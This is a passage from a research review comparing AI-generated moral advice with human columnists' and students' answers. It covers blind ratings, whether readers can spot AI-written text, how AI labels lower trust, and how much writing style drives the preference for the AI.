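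The pilot's timings support his point. Lay raters in the direct-choice group took a median of 29 minutes to judge about ten dilemmas and fill in a short questionnaire, which is less than three minutes per dilemma. The two answers to each dilemma total about 665 words, which take nearly three minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute, and the raters also had to read the letter, so many of them must have skimmed. The experts took a median of 39 minutes, or about four minutes per dilemma, enough to read everything once but with little time to think it over.

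However, skimming hurts Appiah only if careful reading reveals merits in his advice but not in GPT-4's. That is plausible, given how much of the trust-fund reply is padding. The experts read more slowly and knew more about ethics, yet they chose GPT-4 slightly more often than Appiah. But there were only eleven experts, which is too few to settle the matter.

Marcus and the Wharton researchers, Terwiesch and Meincke, disagree more deeply about what the ratings are for, though both sides assume that ethical dilemmas usually have no single right answer. Marcus concludes that a crowd's quick verdict can't show that one answer is better than another. Terwiesch and Meincke conclude that the best available measure is how useful the advice seems to the person with the dilemma. They would have liked to ask the letter writers, but the column prints letters anonymously, so they asked raters to imagine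 being in the letter writer's position. Even by their own standard, the ratings are therefore second-hand, because someone who imagines hiding a trust fund for 15 years doesn't have to live with the consequences of confessing and may value quite different things in the advice.

### Is a newspaper column a fair sample of expert advice?

Terwiesch and Meincke say that they tested Appiah's writing in the New York Times, not his ability to advise people. The difference matters because a column has two audiences. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Professor and NYT 'Ethicist' Kwame Anthony Appiah wins Kluge Prize* (2024), Appiah said that his answers have to interest general readers as well as the person who asked. He said that his training usually lets him write an answer, though he sometimes analyses people's situations instead of telling them what to do. According to Current Affairs, he has also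 said that he wants to show readers how to think about questions in their own lives.

The Wharton raters judged only how useful the advice would be to the letter writer. A very good column may score a 4 if it explains an interesting distinction to a million readers but leaves the letter writer to draw the conclusion. GPT-4 had a similar disadvantage in the pilot, because the researchers had told it to write like a columnist. Howe and colleagues gave GPT-4 no such instruction, so it could address the person with the problem, while the human writers also had to entertain other readers. This may have contributed to the size of GPT-4's lead.

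In other ways the column gives the human an advantage. Appiah has time to think and can consult specialists. In the sample reply the researchers showed GPT-4, he cites a scholar of Judaism on whether parents may disinherit children who marry outside the faith. Fact-checkers also verify what he takes from sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He told the interviewer that getting the facts clear is often an important part of working out what one ought to do. But raters can't easily tell whether someone has checked a claim. If GPT-4 had confidently stated an invented fact, most raters would have missed it, and the advice might have seemed just as useful.

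Appiah's reputation as a philosopher does not guarantee that he gives good advice either. In Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, the psychologist Ana Gantman describes experiments in which people learned a word-search game. Advice from the top scorers helped them no more than advice from low scorers, because people who do something well don't always know how they do it. Gantman uses this to argue that people are poor judges of advisers. The result also weakens the inference that advice as good as an expert's must be good, since knowing a lot about ethics is a different skill from helping a stranger with a dilemma.

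Language models have also done well outside ethics at giving one written answer to one written question. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians blindly rated GPT-4's psychological advice as comparable to or better than that of experts writing for a Swedish national newspaper. The researchers limit their conclusion to this "specific, structured, textual format". *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used 50 requests for help from an online forum about self-discipline. Expert raters scored GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the forum's top-rated comments. To the researchers' surprise, they also scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every quality. Newer models' advice is therefore not always rated higher, so we can't assume that GPT-4o's successors would have a larger lead over Appiah than its own slight one.

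Professionals who advise people in person can do much that a columnist can't. A hospital ethicist, for example, can question the patient, the family and the doctors before recommending anything, and can change the recommendation if one of them objects. When asked how people should seek help with embarrassing problems, Appiah suggested talking to friends, counsellors, clergy or therapists, because thinking aloud with a helpful person is often better than brooding alone. In all three comparisons, though, the human and the model each got one letter and wrote one reply. When the man with the trust fund mentioned that his relatives had always advised him to keep it secret, neither Appiah nor GPT-4 could ask him why.

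## Can readers tell which moral answer a model wrote?

In most experiments, readers who know that a model wrote some of the answers identify them better than chance, but are still wrong three or four times in ten. Readers who haven't been told this rarely suspect it. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, only seven of the 286 raters suspected an AI before the researchers mentioned one.

### A second look at the ten pairs

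The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair. They showed the raters the same ten pairs again and asked which explanation the chatbot had written. Before the experiment, they had predicted that people would do no better than guessing.

That prediction was wrong. The median rater chose correctly in seven of the ten pairs, and 80.1% of raters chose correctly in at least six. Only about 38% would have done so by guessing at random. 82% of raters identified GPT-4's explanation about trying on a shirt in a store, but only 58% identified its explanation about setting a fire.

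The share of participants who guessed right on more than five of the ten pairs was 80%. The share of correct guesses, averaged over the ten pairs, was 71%. These measures can differ widely. If every participant had got exactly six pairs right, the first figure would be 100% and the second 60%. Some reports get the 80% figure wrong. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, wrote that participants could distinguish the AI's responses "in about 80% of cases". Reynolds (2024), in *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’*, reported the result correctly.

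Raters who had talked to chatbots more in the previous month did no better than the rest, and age, education and politics didn't predict accuracy either. But most raters had little experience with chatbots, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of heavy use.

### Was GPT-4 too good to pass for a student?

Aharoni told PsyPost, the psychology news site that published Dolan's article, that people could recognize the AI "because it was too good". The machine would then have failed the moral Turing test because of its merits, as Allen, Varner and Zinser feared in 2000. The paper itself offers perceived superiority as only one possible explanation among others.

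Two results count against the idea that raters recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. First, GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for the moral transgressions than for the conventional ones. If raters had relied on quality, they should have identified GPT-4 more easily in the moral pairs, but they did slightly worse there (70% correct, against 73% for the conventional pairs).

Participants in Howe and colleagues' surveys clearly preferred GPT-4's advice to the columnists' but could not tell which answer came from a computer. Only 54% identified it correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second, no better than chance.

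Aharoni and colleagues also asked the raters how the two kinds of explanation seemed to differ. From a list, 70% picked word choice, 70% length, 58% emotionality, 48% rationality, 40% clarity and 37% grammar. The raters gave these reasons after making their guesses, so they may have been explaining a hunch. Length can't be enough on its own, because readers in Howe's first survey were still close to chance even though GPT-4 wrote twice as many words as the columnists.

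Meincke and colleagues suggest that Aharoni's raters could spot GPT-4 because nobody had told it to imitate a human expert's style. But Howe and colleagues gave it no such instruction either. Two other differences between the experiments look more important:

- *Number of examples.* Howe's participants saw a single pair. Aharoni's saw ten pairs twice, which gave them the chance to notice that one style kept coming back. GPT-4's explanations ran from 331 to 467 characters, while the students' ranged from 192 to 560.
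- *The human writers.* When readers choose between two texts, recognizing the student is as useful as recognizing the machine. A student's few sentences on a form probably look casual beside GPT-4's, and a columnist's edited reply does not.

The second difference can't be the whole explanation, because The Decoder reports that raters often identified the AI's text in both of Dillion and colleagues' studies, including the one that compared GPT-4o with Appiah. The article gives no accuracy figure.

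Aharoni and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could test the "too good" idea by checking whether raters who preferred GPT-4's explanation in a pair were also more likely to attribute it to the computer.

### Answers rewritten to look human

Garcia and colleagues looked more closely at whether readers can tell human answers from AI answers, using verdicts and justifications they had collected from ordinary people and from the older models davinci-002 and davinci-003. Their main experiment had 230 readers in three groups. Each reader saw about 45 answers one at a time, knew that some came from humans and some from an AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

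The first group, who read answers by people and by davinci-002, identified the source 64% of the time, and the second group, who read answers by people and by the newer davinci-003, did so 71% of the time. Average accuracy was the same in Aharoni's experiment, but those readers chose between two texts, which is easier than judging one. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, readers who judge 71% of single texts correctly would judge about 78% of pairs correctly. So davinci-003 may have been easier to spot than GPT-4, perhaps partly because Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar in both sets of explanations, while Garcia's human-written answers still had typos.

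The newer of the two models, davinci-003, was easier to identify. Garcia and colleagues describe it as more pedantic and repetitive. When asked whether it is appropriate to leave a man by the side of the road to protect your car's leather upholstery, davinci-003 restated nearly the whole question before giving a reason, then made the same point in two more sentences. Readers also identified the source more accurately in moral scenarios than in those without moral stakes, but only when the model was davinci-003.

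For the third group, the researchers had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's answers. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple words, stay under 120 characters, make an occasional spelling mistake and imitate three real human answers. It made too many spelling mistakes, so they corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers then matched the human ones in length and number of typos.

The rewriting made detection harder in every type of scenario. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge problem, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

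### What readers take as signs of a machine

Garcia and colleagues found that readers tended to attribute an answer to a human if it was short, contained typos or used the first person. The table gives each effect size as Cohen's d.

| Feature that suggested a human | davinci-002 group | davinci-003 group | Rewritten davinci-002 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0.01 |
| Typos | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
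| First person | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.09 |

Most of these effects are very large. In the first two groups, the features were good clues because the models wrote longer answers and rarely made spelling mistakes. After the rewriting equalized length, readers stopped relying on it. They still treated typos as a human trait, although typos were now just as common in the model's answers. The rewriting instructions did not mention the first person, so that clue remained as strong as before.

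Such clues depend heavily on the model and the question. GPT-3.5 avoided the first person, but GPT-4 began almost every answer with "In my opinion" until Aharoni and colleagues cut the phrase. A reader who had learned the clue from GPT-3.5 would have guessed wrong about GPT-4.

Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier on the texts and measured how much each word contributed to its predictions. "Appropriate", which the models copied from the question, was a strong sign of an AI answer, and readers often treated it as one. Words that signal formal reasoning, such as "additionally" and "reason", were also strong signs. In the rewritten answers, the telltale words included "save" and "sacrificing".

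Readers seem to expect a machine to count lives, and the models did talk about saving lives more often than the human writers did. But neither model was more likely than the human writers to endorse sacrificing one person for several, and davinci-003 endorsed it less often in personal dilemmas. A reader who takes talk of saving lives for cold calculation may therefore correctly guess that a model wrote the answer but misunderstand its moral position.

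### Newer models

Most of these clues appeared in answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of one generation of models. Recent evidence on whether people can recognize a model comes mainly from general conversation. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, judges in 15-minute chats took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time when researchers told the model to play a human character. Without such instructions, GPT-4.5 passed for human 36% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

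The gap between the first figure and the other two suggests that readers would find a current model's moral texts hard to spot if it were told to write like a person, and easier to spot in its default style, which chatbot users normally see.

The Wharton pilot came closer to the first case, since the researchers had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's column. They asked people who saw both sources which advice was more useful, but didn't ask them to guess who wrote it. Knowledge at Wharton nevertheless writes that these people "could not tell the difference" between the AI's responses and the human's.

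Suspicion can also fall on real people, as it did on many of the human advisers in Maier and colleagues' live chats.

### Do people agree less with answers they think a machine wrote?

Garcia and colleagues scored a reader's agreement with an answer as 1 if the reader accepted both its verdict and its justification, 0.5 if the reader accepted only one, and 0 if neither. Across the first two groups, readers agreed more with answers they believed a human had written, whoever the real author was. The gap was largest in scenarios without moral stakes (d = 0.67), smaller in personal dilemmas (d = 0.50) and smallest in impersonal ones (d = 0.31).

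This is the paper's main finding. Oddly, the same readers agreed more with the models' answers than with the humans' on personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people like the models' moral reasoning but attribute it to humans.

The two halves of that conclusion come from different models, which makes it weaker than it looks. The preference for the models' answers came mainly from davinci-003, and with that model readers' beliefs about the author made almost no difference on personal dilemmas (d = 0.11, not statistically reliable). With davinci-002, those beliefs made a large difference (d = 0.84), but readers did not reliably prefer the model's answers. Garcia and colleagues mention this split among their limitations. Unlike Aharoni and colleagues, they did not register their analyses in advance.

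The link between belief and agreement does appear elsewhere, including in the rewritten set (d = 0.40). The licensed clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* could not tell GPT-4's psychological advice from that of newspaper experts, yet they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to advice they thought an expert had written.

Garcia and colleagues attribute the link to favouritism towards one's own group, arguing that readers mark an answer down because they think an outsider wrote it. But they measured readers' beliefs about who wrote each answer rather than controlling them, so the influence could equally run the other way. A reader who finds an answer wrong or heartless may conclude that a machine wrote it.

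For example, suppose a reader agrees with 60 of 100 answers, disagrees with 40, and only then guesses who wrote each one. They attribute 24 of the answers they agreed with (40%) to an AI, along with 24 of those they disagreed with (60%). The reader has then agreed with 24 of the 48 answers they attributed to an AI (50%) and 36 of the 52 they attributed to a human (69%). This 19-point gap appears even though the reader's beliefs about authorship had no effect on agreement.

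A third possibility is that something in the text produces both reactions. Stiff, repetitive prose might be unpersuasive and also sound like a machine.

In the same paper, long answers made readers much more likely to suspect an AI. If suspicion itself lowered agreement, readers should have agreed less with long answers, but Garcia and colleagues found no reliable sign that they did. This is only weak evidence against the favouritism explanation, because the drop in agreement could be too small to detect, or long answers could offset it by giving better reasons.

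Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning labels to the same text, so that neither the reader's opinion nor the wording can influence the label. In *Me vs. the machine*, researchers did this with advice from ChatGPT. Participants who thought another online worker had written the advice rated it more effective, better and more authentic than did those who knew ChatGPT had written it.

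## How do ratings change when readers are told that AI wrote the advice?

Readers usually think a little less of moral advice once they know that an AI wrote it. The drop is larger when they judge the author than when they judge the text. Many more people reject the AI if they must choose an adviser before reading any advice.

### From machines that decide to machines that advise

Psychologists were studying people's dislike of moral machines before ChatGPT existed. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray ran nine studies on machines that make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked the idea even when the machine's decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion by limiting machines to an advisory role or by presenting them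 as more expert or more able to feel. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

A chatbot that gives moral advice leaves the decision to the user and explains its reasoning in ordinary language. In most earlier experiments on algorithm aversion, the algorithm was hypothetical or gave a recommendation without reasons. Meincke and colleagues expected people to be less averse to a language model because they can read its reasoning and judge it before using the advice.

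### GPT-4 against The Ethicist, with and without labels

After their pilot, Meincke and colleagues tested this expectation on 642 people from Prolific. The journal accepted their plan before they ran the experiment, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Each participant saw five of the pilot's 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist and imagined being the person who had sent in the letter. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

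- *No advice* (219 people). They read only the letter and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT.
- *Labelled advice* (211 people). They read Appiah's answer and GPT-4's, each with a truthful label above it, and chose the one that would be more useful to the letter writer.
- *Unlabelled advice* (212 people). They read the same two answers and got the same question, but saw no labels.

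The no-advice group chose the AI for 27.4% of dilemmas, the labelled group for 46.8% and the unlabelled group for 53.7%.

The label reduced GPT-4's share of choices from 53.7% to 46.8%, or about 7 choices in 100. The corresponding odds are 1.16 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.32. The published ratio is 1.38 because the paper's model includes random effects for participants and dilemmas. The 95% interval for the published ratio is 1.10 to 1.73, so the reduction may be as small as 2 choices in 100 or as large as 13.

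The gap between the no-advice group and the labelled group is almost three times as large, at 19 points, but it is much harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people discovering how good the AI's advice is. However, the groups also answered different questions, since the no-advice group chose an adviser and the labelled group compared two texts. Someone can find the AI's text more useful and still want to hear from a person. Howe and colleagues' participants did this when they picked GPT-4's answers and then said they wanted a human for their own problems.

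Meincke and colleagues report that they changed the wording of the question from the original plan, and acknowledge that this may explain part of the 19 points. Only the comparison of labelled with unlabelled advice is free of confounds, because both groups judged the same texts and answered the same question.

Results on four dilemmas suggest that reading the advice did matter. On these, people who had read the labelled answers chose the AI less often than people who had read nothing, by more than chance would explain. The four included the letter about strangers' beach gear and one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. If the new wording alone had moved people towards the AI, it should have done so on these letters too.

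Meincke and colleagues note that the four letters were less emotional than others, such as those about infidelity, and that Appiah's advice on them was more definite than GPT-4's. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and four cases are too few to test it. Still, the reversal qualifies their main conclusion, since seeing a model's advice makes people more willing to accept it only if they like the advice.

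### A penalty for the machine or a bonus for the expert?

People in both advice groups also scored each answer for usefulness from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the paper's statistical model.

| | Appiah's advice | GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 5.18 | 4.90 |
| Without labels | 4.94 | 5.05 |

With labels, Appiah had a small lead of 0.28 points (d = 0.18). Without them, the two were close to tied, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points, a difference that is not statistically reliable.

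Labelling the advice with its source lowered GPT-4's rating by 0.15 points, a drop too small to be statistically reliable, and raised Appiah's by 0.24. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people mark the advice down only because an AI generated it, but more than half of the change in the gap between the two ratings may come from respect for a human expert. The experiment can't separate this from dislike of a machine, because every participant in the labelled group saw both labels.

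The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Meincke and colleagues point out. A programming error removed the attention checks planned after each dilemma, so the only check left was to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word. Careless answers would tend to hide real differences between the groups. Participants also gave their opinion only once and never acted on any advice. GPT-4 was imitating Appiah's style, so the results may not apply to chatbots' usual style.

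### The same text with a different author

*Me vs. the machine*, by Osborne and Bailey, is a simpler test because only the stated author changed. The researchers asked ChatGPT what to tell a friend who finds it hard to be authentic when dating. Its four-sentence reply recommended self-awareness, self-acceptance and honesty about one's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers showed this reply to 527 people, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and the others that another online worker had. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

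| Rating | Told that ChatGPT wrote it | Told that a person wrote it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 5.30 | 5.85 | 0.45 |
| High quality | 5.41 | 5.74 | 0.30 |
| Authentic | 5.02 | 5.78 | 0.59 |
| Would recommend it | 5.32 | 5.72 | 0.33 |

Because readers were randomly assigned the name they saw, the belief that an AI wrote the text must have caused the lower scores. This makes it more plausible that the same belief caused some of the disagreement Garcia and colleagues observed with answers suspected to be from an AI.

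The penalty is large enough to change how the AI's ratings compare with those of ordinary people. In an earlier study, 168 people rated the same reply without any label, along with a reply by one of 95 online workers. The workers' replies averaged 5.23 for effectiveness, 4.98 for quality and 5.62 for authenticity, and ChatGPT's reply scored higher on all three. Its labelled scores in the table are higher than the workers' on quality, about equal on effectiveness and lower on authenticity. This comparison is rough because the two groups of raters came from different online panels.

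The pattern is similar when people compare ChatGPT's advice with their own. Participants who wrote advice for the same friend and knew which text was ChatGPT's rated the two texts about equally on effectiveness and quality. Those who believed that a person had written ChatGPT's text rated it above their own (d = 0.25 for effectiveness and 0.47 for quality).

Dating advice is probably close to the worst case for an AI. Osborne and Bailey chose the topic because an earlier survey had shown that people especially want a human for it. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), 283 people gave relationships an average of 80.6, compared with 62.9 across ten topics. They leaned toward AI only for technology and software, at 46.1. The question about the friend also contained the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to the quality whose ratings the label lowered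 most.

### Lower marks for the author but not for the advice

The label had a narrower effect on more practical advice. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer questions such as how to save money, quit smoking or eat more healthily. In two experiments with 1,301 US participants in total, they told some people that a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot" had written the answer and told the others nothing about the author.

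Readers who were told that AI wrote the advice rated the author as less competent, by 0.43 points out of 7 in one experiment and 0.30 in the other (d of about 0.4 and 0.3). But they rated the text itself just as highly, and equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, ruled out even a small effect on those ratings. The researchers found no reliable drop in people's intention to follow the advice, though a small drop remains possible.

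A third experiment, with 1,003 people, included answers from real experts on public problems such as pandemic preparedness. Without labels, people rated the AI and human authors about equally competent (5.35 and 5.32). With labels, the AI's rating fell to 4.95 and the human's rose to 5.47. Only the AI's drop was statistically reliable, so most of the gap came from lower ratings for the AI, unlike in the Ethicist experiment.

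One sentence in the paper's methods section, read literally, means that people in the labelled groups rated the text before learning who wrote it, so the label could not have affected those ratings. This is probably a mistake, because the researchers also write that they randomized the order of the ratings, so some people would have judged the AI author's competence before rating the text. But the finding that the label does not lower ratings of the advice depends on people having seen the label first.

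If the finding is sound, several differences could explain why the label hurt the text in the dating experiment and not here:

- *The comparison group.* Osborne and Bailey told their comparison group that a person had written the text. Böhm and colleagues named no author in these comparisons, and a human name may raise ratings by itself.
- *The topic.* Readers can check a tip on saving money against common sense. Advice on being authentic with a partner may seem hollow if the adviser has never had one.
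- *The label.* The word "knowledgeable" may have softened the effect.

Moral advice probably lies between the two topics. Readers can examine the reasons for themselves, but many also care whether the adviser understands what is at stake for them.

### Why people trust an artificial moral adviser less

In the labelling experiments, people judged a text, its author or both. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked people directly how much they trusted the adviser. They wrote the advice themselves and limited it to a verdict and a one-sentence reason, so the AI's prose style could not affect the answers.

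The first experiment had 1,008 participants in the UK and used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers and somebody must decide whether to smother a crying baby who will give them away. Participants gave their own view, then read the verdict of either a human expert or an AI. Some verdicts were *utilitarian*, accepting the killing because of its consequences for everyone. The others were based on a duty not to kill. The human and the AI gave the same reasons for each kind of verdict.

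Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. The test statistics imply a gap in trust of about d = 0.4. A second experiment, with 1,030 people, found the same result. It added dilemmas about whether to help strangers or people close to you, such as whether to give money to a charity that saves children's lives abroad or to a fund for a guide dog for a child at your son's school.

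Participants also tended to distrust advisers who endorsed killing one person as a means of saving others, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Disagreement with the advice explains only part of this distrust, which remained after Myers and Everett accounted for each participant's own view of the dilemma.

It is less clear whether people penalise AI advisers more than human ones for giving utilitarian advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises the research as showing that people trust AI advisers less than humans, "particularly" when the AI's advice is utilitarian. But in the second experiment, once the analysis allowed for participants' own views, endorsing a killing reduced trust in the human adviser more than it reduced trust in the AI. Trust in the AI was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

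Myers and Everett suggest that people already expect a machine to be utilitarian, and participants were more surprised when the AI rejected the utilitarian option than when it accepted it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, again found that people trusted human advisers more than AI, but here the gap was wider for utilitarian advice. The British result may therefore not hold elsewhere.

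This expectation can be wrong. In Garcia and colleagues' experiment, davinci-003 was reluctant to sacrifice one person, so people may distrust a model partly for a kind of reasoning that it doesn't use.

Myers and Everett also found that participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree with that adviser again, but agreeing with an AI did not raise their expectations in the same way. This could slow the growth of trust in AI advice that Meincke and colleagues hope for.

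### Who accepts moral advice from a chatbot

Average penalties for advice labelled as AI-written hide large differences between people. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI depends on the system, the person and the context, so no single figure can describe it.

In their two US surveys, Zheng and colleagues found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 in March 2025 and 0.33 in September 2025, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. Religious institutions, however, have been wary, and a Catholic website dropped the title from its AI "priest" within two days of launch after a public backlash.

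The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often from everyone, including friends and family. In the researchers' model, this general habit accounts for about 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second.

Belief in the moral authority of chatbots accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the link, but the evidence that religious people hold this belief more strongly is mixed. Zheng and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that chatbots are trusted authorities for moral advice. In the first survey, each extra point on the seven-point scale of religious practice went with about 0.2 points more agreement, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. In the second survey, the figure was 0.16 before that adjustment and 0.07 after it, and the adjusted figure was not statistically reliable. The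 claim therefore rests mostly on the first survey, which had 348 people. Neither survey tested how religious people rate a particular piece of advice, with or without an AI label.

Good experiences with AI advice may matter more than background. In Böhm and colleagues' final experiment, 1,004 people read two unlabelled answers about fake news, one by an expert and one by ChatGPT, and on average rated ChatGPT's higher. The researchers then told half of them who had written each answer. Everyone then chose an adviser on a new subject, such as global warming, without seeing any advice on it. Of those who had learned the sources, 32% chose the AI, compared with 23% of those who had not.

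The increase came from people who had preferred ChatGPT's answer and then learned that ChatGPT had written it. Among people who learned the sources, the odds of choosing the AI next doubled with each point by which they had rated ChatGPT's answer above the expert's. Ratings made no difference to the choice for people who never learned the sources. Two thirds of the informed group still wanted the human expert.

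### What blind ratings can predict

The table lists the effects of an AI label on ratings, as Cohen's d. A negative value means people gave lower ratings when they knew or believed the source was an AI.

| What people judged | Compared with | Effect of the AI label | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of GPT-4's advice on Ethicist dilemmas | No label | About −0.1 (not reliable) | Meincke and colleagues |
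| Practical tips | No label | About 0 | Böhm and colleagues |
| Competence of the author of those tips | No label | −0.3 to −0.4 | Böhm and colleagues |
| Dating advice | A human label | −0.30 to −0.59 | *Me vs. the machine* |
| Trust in an adviser on moral dilemmas | A human adviser | About −0.4 | Myers and Everett |

The penalty for labeling a text as AI-written is close to zero when people judge how useful or credible the text is and nobody claims that a human wrote it. It is moderate when people judge the author, or when the alternative is a text they think a person wrote. These experiments also differ in topic and model, so the pattern is only suggestive.

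A penalty of this size can erase a narrow lead but not a wide one. GPT-4 and Appiah were nearly level in blind ratings, so a label was enough to put Appiah ahead. Howe and colleagues' raters chose GPT-4 over general advice columnists about 73% of the time. If a label reduced those odds by the same factor of 1.38, they would still choose GPT-4 about 66% of the time.

In live chats run by Maier and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 well above lay advisers even though they knew which one they were talking to. They trusted it more and found it more rational (d = 0.98) and more convincing (d = 0.91). Because every participant knew the source, the experiment can't show how much disclosure lowered the ratings.

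Blind ratings are a worse guide to whether people will consult a chatbot, because someone with a dilemma has to pick an adviser before seeing any advice. When researchers offered people that choice, only about a quarter to a third picked the AI.

Those figures probably understate real use, because the alternative was always a human expert who was available immediately and free of charge. Few people who want advice at night can reach an expert. They can ask a chatbot, wait until a friend is awake, or ask nobody. The satisfied users in the British poll that Christian Daily International reported presumably knew they were using AI, but that result covers only people who had already tried it, so it leaves out those with the strongest aversion.

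A drop in ratings after disclosure may be a poor guide to how far the advice changes people's minds. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, people moved their moral judgements towards the AI's advice although they trusted it less than a human's. In four studies of moral persuasion for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the effects of AI and human advisers.

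Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could show an AI's recommendation beside a human expert's and let people weigh the arguments before learning which is which. This would remove the penalty for AI authorship while people are reading, but the researchers admit that it raises questions about manipulation. It would also delay telling people which advice came from the AI, a fact that mattered to most of Howe and colleagues' participants.

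## How much of the preference is due to writing style?

Raters who prefer a model's moral answer may be responding more to its prose than to its moral reasoning. Language models write grammatical, orderly and fairly formal text on any subject. People usually have to take some care to write this way, so readers have good reason to treat such prose as a sign that the writer has thought the question through. But a model writes this way whether its reasons are good or bad. Most of the experiments compare a human's reasons in the human's words with a model's reasons in the model's words, so a preference for the model's answer could come from its reasons or its wording.

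### The dispute over GPT-4's ten explanations

Warren, Nichols and colleagues argue that writing style leads people to see language models as morally superior in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, their response to Aharoni and colleagues in Scientific Reports. As Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, specialised vocabulary and other "advanced psycholinguistic features" incline readers to see the machine as morally superior.

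Aharoni and Nahmias replied to the critique in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite both papers for the view that people judge a model's morality more by its wording than by the quality of its reasoning. If that describes the reply accurately, the two sides disagree less than the critique's title suggests, but a shared citation is weak evidence of what either side argued.

In the original paper, Aharoni and colleagues acknowledged that style and content may be hard to separate even conceptually, because readers use word choice to infer what a message means and how good it is. They suggested that later researchers match length more closely, or avoid prose by collecting moral responses in another form, such as illustrations.

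No analysis of the ten original pairs can settle the dispute, because GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in both wording and reasons. In the robbery pair, a rater who prefers GPT-4's appeal to violated rights may like the more learned vocabulary, or may think that a violated right is a better reason than harm to an innocent man.

The ratings give mixed evidence on whether style explains the preference. GPT-4 was rated higher on intelligence and rationality but not on compassion, which is roughly the pattern formal prose would produce. But style alone doesn't explain why GPT-4's lead was larger for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention, since the model presumably wrote about both in much the same way.

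### What the usual controls leave in

Researchers have tried to control for style by matching length, deleting phrases that reveal whether a person or a model wrote the advice, and having the model imitate the human's writing.

In Howe and colleagues' second survey, people still preferred GPT-4's advice when the texts were matched for length. Aharoni and colleagues only capped length. They also varied the line spacing to make the texts look more alike, but deliberately left the other differences because more instructions would have pushed GPT-4 further from its natural way of writing. Matching length doesn't control for vocabulary, tone, sentence structure or the order of the points, and a model that has to halve its answer may drop reasons along with padding.

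Aharoni and colleagues deleted giveaway phrases so that raters would judge content more than form, but such edits mainly hide the author, which keeps algorithm aversion out of the ratings. The writing style remains, and in their experiment enough of it remained for most raters to recognise GPT-4 once they knew that a chatbot was involved. Even successfully hiding the author doesn't prove that two styles are alike, since Howe's participants preferred GPT-4's answers without being able to recognise them.

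Imitation is the strictest of these controls. In Meincke and colleagues' study, GPT-4 lost its lead in the separate scores when it imitated Appiah's column, but this may also be because Appiah is a stronger opponent than the other human writers. Imitation also controls only for the features researchers check, in this case length and layout. A model that has read one of Appiah's replies can copy the kinds of consideration he raises as well as his phrasing.

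### A warm manner and a logical one

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's manner. They had 447 people in China talk to the chatbot about personal stress for twenty turns, or about six minutes. Some talked to a warm version that expressed care and used emojis, and others to a "competent" version that was formal, logical and brisk.

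Each participant then read a moral dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the harm was less serious. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harming one person to spare others or refused on principle. Participants rated the chatbot's moral agency (whether it seemed able to make deliberate choices and answer for them), moral emotion (whether it seemed to care) and trustworthiness.

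On average, a warm manner didn't make the chatbot seem much more caring, and a formal one didn't make it seem much more capable of moral choice. The effect of manner depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more and attribute more moral emotion to it. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal chatbot, especially if it recommended sacrificing one person to save several. These opposite effects cancel out in an average. A study using only one kind of dilemma would have found that warmth helps or that it hurts, depending on the dilemma.

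These results are evidence against the simple version of the style explanation, in which a pleasant tone earns a high moral rating whatever the subject. They don't show how much of a model's lead over human writers comes from style, because Zhang and Zhao had no human adviser for comparison and measured the moral capacity people saw in the chatbot rather than the quality of its advice. Their participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated.

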